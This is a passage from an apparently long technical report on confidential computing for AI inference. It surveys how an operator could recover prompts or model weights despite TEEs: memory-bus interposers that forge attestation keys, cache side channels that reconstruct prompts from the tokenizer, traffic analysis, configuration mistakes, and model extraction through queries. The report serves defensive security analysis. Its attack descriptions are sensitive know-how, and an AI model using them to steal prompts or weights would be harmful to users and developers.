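Partial shielding works worse for a prompt than for a model's weights, even though the prompt is much smaller. A thief who copies one layer of Kimi K3's weights still lacks the other 92, but one layer's hidden states or KV cache may be enough to recover the whole prompt. In DeepSeek-V3, one layer's cache for the lawyer's contract is 11.5 MB of the 0.7 GB total. If the KV-Cloak result also holds for DeepSeek's compressed cache, shielding 60 of the 61 layers would not protect the contract at all.

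The difference in size also makes prompts easier for an attacker to get out than weights. Under RAND's example of a limit on outgoing data, stealing 1.4 TB of weights would take 20 years, but stealing the text of the contract would take 18 seconds.

Prompts need protecting only briefly if the provider deletes the caches along with the text. If a cache stays on disk, an operator who failed to read a prompt during inference could still recover it later. Each prompt also needs fresh masks or noise, whereas a developer can disguise a model's weights once and use them for months.

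Keeping the weights secret also helps protect prompts, because the near-perfect recovery rates come from tests in which the attacker had the weights or a shuffled copy of them. Users of an open model lack this extra protection, as do users whose model provider also runs the hardware.

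## What an operator can still learn

A TEE stops the operator from reading memory directly, but the operator still has physical access to the hardware, runs the host's software and carries the network traffic. Each of these can reveal something about prompts or weights, and mistakes in the setup can reveal far more. The operator can also query the model and learn from its answers, which no TEE prevents.

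### Physical access

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on the TEEs of server processors. All three use an *interposer*, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

**Battering RAM** comes from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham. Its interposer redirects memory requests, which lets an attacker access protected data and, according to The Hacker News (2025), corrupt or replay it. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros. The software fixes that Intel and AMD issued after the same team's 2024 attack, BadRAM, did not stop Battering RAM.

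**WireTap**, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is a passive attack. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the device costs less than $1,000 in second-hand parts. The researchers used it to extract the key that a machine uses to sign its SGX attestations. This took 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the machine was "in fully trusted status" at the time.

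**TEE.fail** (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extends WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The team tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 processors. They built their listening equipment for under $1,000, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. On Intel's chips, the attack also requires control of the host's operating system, which the operator of a rented machine already has.

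| Attack | Hardware affected | Cost | What the researchers obtained | Effect on GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Data from protected memory | None reported |
| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | None reported |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | A key that can vouch for SGX and TDX attestations, and signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD | An unprotected program passed the check |

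WireTap and TEE.fail both exploit memory encryption without counters. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature didn't help, because it only restricts the host's software.

### What a stolen attestation key is worth

An attestation key is more useful to an operator than a partial view of memory. SGX and TDX attestations both depend on a key that a single Intel enclave protects on each machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that counted as fully up to date. They could then sign any attestation on any computer, without running a TEE.

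With such a key, the hospital in the earlier example could report the approved measurements to the developer's key service, receive the data key and decrypt 1.4 TB of weights in ordinary memory. A cloud operator could send the lawyer's computer a false attestation containing the operator's own public key. Both checks would pass because every signature would be valid. An operator could use one compromised machine to deceive every customer who accepts any genuine Intel processor.

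Chuang and colleagues defeated GPU attestation in dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running programs in TDX, by presenting the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. They then ran the front end of a language model with no TEE protection, and the front end still passed Nvidia's check.

A GPU's attestation proves that a genuine GPU with the right settings exists, but customers rely on the processor's TEE to confirm that this GPU is attached to their virtual machine. If an attacker can forge the processor's attestation, customers can no longer confirm the connection, even though the GPU itself has not been broken.

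### What the chipmakers promise

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 among the platforms the research covers. Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD also considers them out of scope and plans no mitigations.

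According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model for the H100 includes an attacker who taps the link between processor and GPU or pulls the GPU out of the server, but not one who opens the chip's package. TEE.fail does not physically touch the GPU or that link. Gu and colleagues add that anyone who compromises the confidential virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protection, because that machine holds all the sensitive data before the GPU does and configures the GPU. Nvidia's protection is therefore only as strong as the protection Intel or AMD provides for the virtual machine.

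The vendors had excluded these attacks before anyone demonstrated them, so they have not broken a promise. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues conclude that "users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud", which seriously weakens that reason for buying it.

A fix for existing chips is unlikely. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption with microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that the older desktop version of SGX resisted attacks of this kind, but that Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. The paper concludes that waiting for new hardware is unrealistic and proposes that an organisation vouch for its machines instead. Some blockchain projects, which often let strangers join with their own servers, are adopting related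 checks, either verifying that a processor is in a known data centre or accepting only processors on a list.

Such checks stop a stranger from joining with a tampered server at home, but they do much less against the operator. A location check confirms that the machine is in the operator's building, which is where the operator would install an interposer. A list of processors doesn't solve the problem for the developer in the hospital example either, because the hospital would physically control every processor on it.

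### Control of the host's software

A software attack suits a dishonest operator better, because it leaves no device for an inspector to find and can work remotely. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes one against AMD's EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and extracted the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The seed is permanently stored in the chip, so an update could fix the flaws but couldn't replace a stolen seed.

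Google and Intel found several vulnerabilities in version 1.0 of Intel's TDX in a joint review, and Microsoft and Intel found several more in the firmware of version 1.5, according to Google's later review of TDX 1.5. Vendors can patch flaws like these, and the verifier can then reject machines with the old firmware.

*Side channels* are harder to remove. They are signals that a program gives off as it runs, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses. Encryption hides the contents of memory but not the addresses a program uses. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) describes an attack called Membuster, which used the addresses on a server's memory wires to recover the words someone looked up in a dictionary program inside SGX.

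*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) obtained a similar result for language models without touching the hardware. Before a model can process a prompt, a program called the tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table. The operator cannot read the table in protected memory, but the host and the virtual machine share the processor's caches, so the operator can observe which parts of the table the tokenizer uses and work out the text from them.

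The researchers reconstructed prompts from a single run, with an average similarity to the original of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. At that accuracy, an operator could probably follow most of the lawyer's contract. All three generations of Intel server processor that the researchers tested were vulnerable. Hornetz and colleagues explain that a confidential GPU does not protect against this attack, because the processor handles the text before the GPU receives anything.

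The researchers notified Intel in November 2025, along with companies that rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Intel's threat model excludes such side channels. In *TDXRay* (2026), AMD takes the same position for its own processors and says that the paper reveals no new vulnerabilities in them. AMD advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

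That advice is practical for the tokenizer. Hornetz and colleagues built a replacement whose memory accesses look the same for every input. It covers Llama 3.2's full vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and even with it, the model's calculations still take most of the running time. *OTRO* (2026) investigates the same kind of defence. Hornetz and colleagues also suggest running a monitor inside the virtual machine to look for signs of spying, such as an unusual number of memory faults. Intel would have to change its hardware to remove the cache signals completely.

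Defences against side channels can also fail. In *single-stepping*, a hostile host interrupts a virtual machine after each instruction to observe it more closely. Intel added a countermeasure to TDX that stopped all the methods known at the time. *TDXploit* then showed how to predict the countermeasure's behaviour and single-step with over 99.99% accuracy, which is higher than without the countermeasure.

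Some companies respond by trusting the operator. When another timing attack on TDX appeared in October 2025, the blockchain company Flashbots concluded that it did not directly affect any of its products. Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (2025) explains that the attack requires a hostile hypervisor, which Flashbots trusts its cloud providers not to run. That may be a sensible business judgement, but it relies on the operator's good behaviour, which a TEE is supposed to make unnecessary.

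### Observing traffic

An observer can still see the number, length and arrival times of encrypted messages. Chat services usually send a reply in small pieces as the model generates it. AES-GCM makes the encrypted text longer than the original by a fixed amount, so if a service sent "Rotterdam" as one piece, an observer could work out that it had nine letters.

*Spill The Beans* (2025) summarises earlier research that recovered whole sentences from the lengths of encrypted tokens, using a language model to guess the words. Other researchers used response times to estimate how many tokens a model had produced, which revealed details such as the target language of a translation.

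Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or measured how well an observer could recognise a conversation's topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. According to CyberInsider, they tested 28 language models with over 21,000 queries each. Their classifiers had to pick out conversations about a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, from a far larger number of ordinary ones. For 17 of the models, a classifier found 5% to 20% of the conversations about the topic without flagging any others.

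A TEE does not change these packets, so moving the model into one would not prevent the attack. The operator also sees more than someone watching the network. Even if the service held back the reply and sent it as one message of a standard size, the host could probably count the tokens by watching transfers between the processor and GPU, since generating each token requires some.

Shared caches create another timing signal. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) shows that reusing stored work across users can expose one user's prompt to another. A prompt that matches something in the cache gets a faster response, so an operator could sign up as an ordinary customer and test guesses about other people's prompts. Giving each user a separate cache prevents this, but the model must then repeat more work.

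The service can hide message lengths by padding every piece of a reply to, for example, 32 bytes. This would make a typical four-letter token eight times as long, but that is still very little data. Hiding the timing has a bigger drawback, because the service has to send tokens at a fixed pace and delay any that are ready early. Relays can hide who sent a request, but the operator can still count the requests that arrive.

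### Why divided models expose more

When a design splits the model between a TEE and an ordinary accelerator, hidden states pass between the two repeatedly. Masks can hide the values in each transfer, but the operator still sees its size and timing. A fully protected GPU avoids these transfers because hidden states stay inside the protected region from one layer to the next.

With a masking scheme that returns to the TEE four times per layer, Kimi K3 makes 372 round trips per token. Each round trip is two transfers, so the operator can time 148,800 transfers during a 200-token reply. When the whole model is protected, the operator can time only a few small transfers per token.

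The sizes of the transfers across the TEE's boundary reveal the length of the prompt. Kimi K3's hidden state for one token takes up 14,336 bytes, with or without a mask. When the contract's hidden states cross the boundary together, the operator sees about 143 MB and can divide by 14,336 to get 10,000 tokens. Padding would hide the exact number, but rounding 10,000 tokens up to 16,000 would make each of these transfers 60% larger. If the TEE also computes attention, the pauses between transfers grow with the length of the conversation.

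Unencrypted transfers can expose the model. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called Hermes, which reconstructed neural networks without any loss by watching the link between processor and GPU. Gu and colleagues say that encrypting this link makes such analysis harder. But they found that even on a confidential H100, the host could change unencrypted fields around the driver's commands to reorder, repeat or drop some commands. A design with more crossings between processor and GPU gives the operator more such opportunities.

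### Bugs and mistakes in the setup

A confidential virtual machine that runs a language model usually contains the Linux kernel, a library such as PyTorch and a large serving program such as vLLM. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how any of this software reads its input could let an attacker run code inside the TEE or copy its memory without invalidating the attestation.

The operator is well placed to exploit such bugs because an enclave reaches the outside world only through the host. The operator can therefore answer the enclave's network requests with malformed data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND's advice to employ a team that searches for unknown flaws, which applies to models at RAND's highest security level.

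Other leaks come from settings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list mistakes that include the following:

| Mistake | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The enclave can run in debug mode | The operator can watch it work, and if it gets the decryption key in this mode, the key can probably also be used outside the TEE |
| The accelerator's protections are switched off | The operator may be able to read weights and prompts in its memory |
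| The key policy accepts requests from outside the enclave | Whoever sends such a request can decrypt the weights |
| Too many people can edit the key policy | Any of them, or an intruder using their account, can grant themselves access |
| The enclave does not check certificates properly | The operator can intercept its messages to the key service |
| The key service does not check attestations properly | The operator can substitute a malicious program |

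An operator who finds a mistake in how the service was built or configured can exploit it without an interposer or a new side channel. Such mistakes are also the easiest weaknesses to fix, since an auditor can find them before launch. Trail of Bits found several in WhatsApp's service, including configuration data missing from the attestation.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a broken algorithm could undermine attestation signatures, memory encryption and the encryption of stored weights. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. They did not name the algorithms, so the effect on attestation or on stored encrypted weights is not public.

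The consequences for confidential inference would depend on which algorithm is weak. An operator who could break the signature scheme could forge attestations without opening a server. If only public-key encryption were weak, the weights on the hospital's disk might stay safe, because systems usually encrypt such files with a secret-key cipher. But an operator who had recorded an earlier key release might be able to recover the data key from it.

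### The model's answers

Even a perfect TEE has to release the model's answers, and anyone who collects enough of them can train an imitation of the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a model owner needs defences against this, but isolating memory does not provide them.

How good the imitation is depends heavily on the number of questions. In the image-classifier tests described earlier, black-box copies were very poor when Zhang and colleagues allowed only a few hundred queries, but came much closer to the original in the SEAL test, which used 45,000 labelled images. Each question to a language model reveals more because the answer is whole paragraphs. RAND gives the example of limiting outgoing data to 70 GB a year for a 1.4 TB model. Copying the weights would then be very slow, but an attacker could still collect about 17.5 billion tokens of answers a year, which is plenty of text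 for training an imitation.

A developer can limit the number of queries, withhold output probabilities and watch for customers who seem to be collecting training data. Watching for such customers conflicts with private inference, because relays and anonymous tokens hide which requests come from the same person. At the hospital, the developer cannot see the requests. The attested program could enforce a query limit itself, but it would have to preserve the count when the hospital restarts the server, and some TEEs have no persistent storage of their own.
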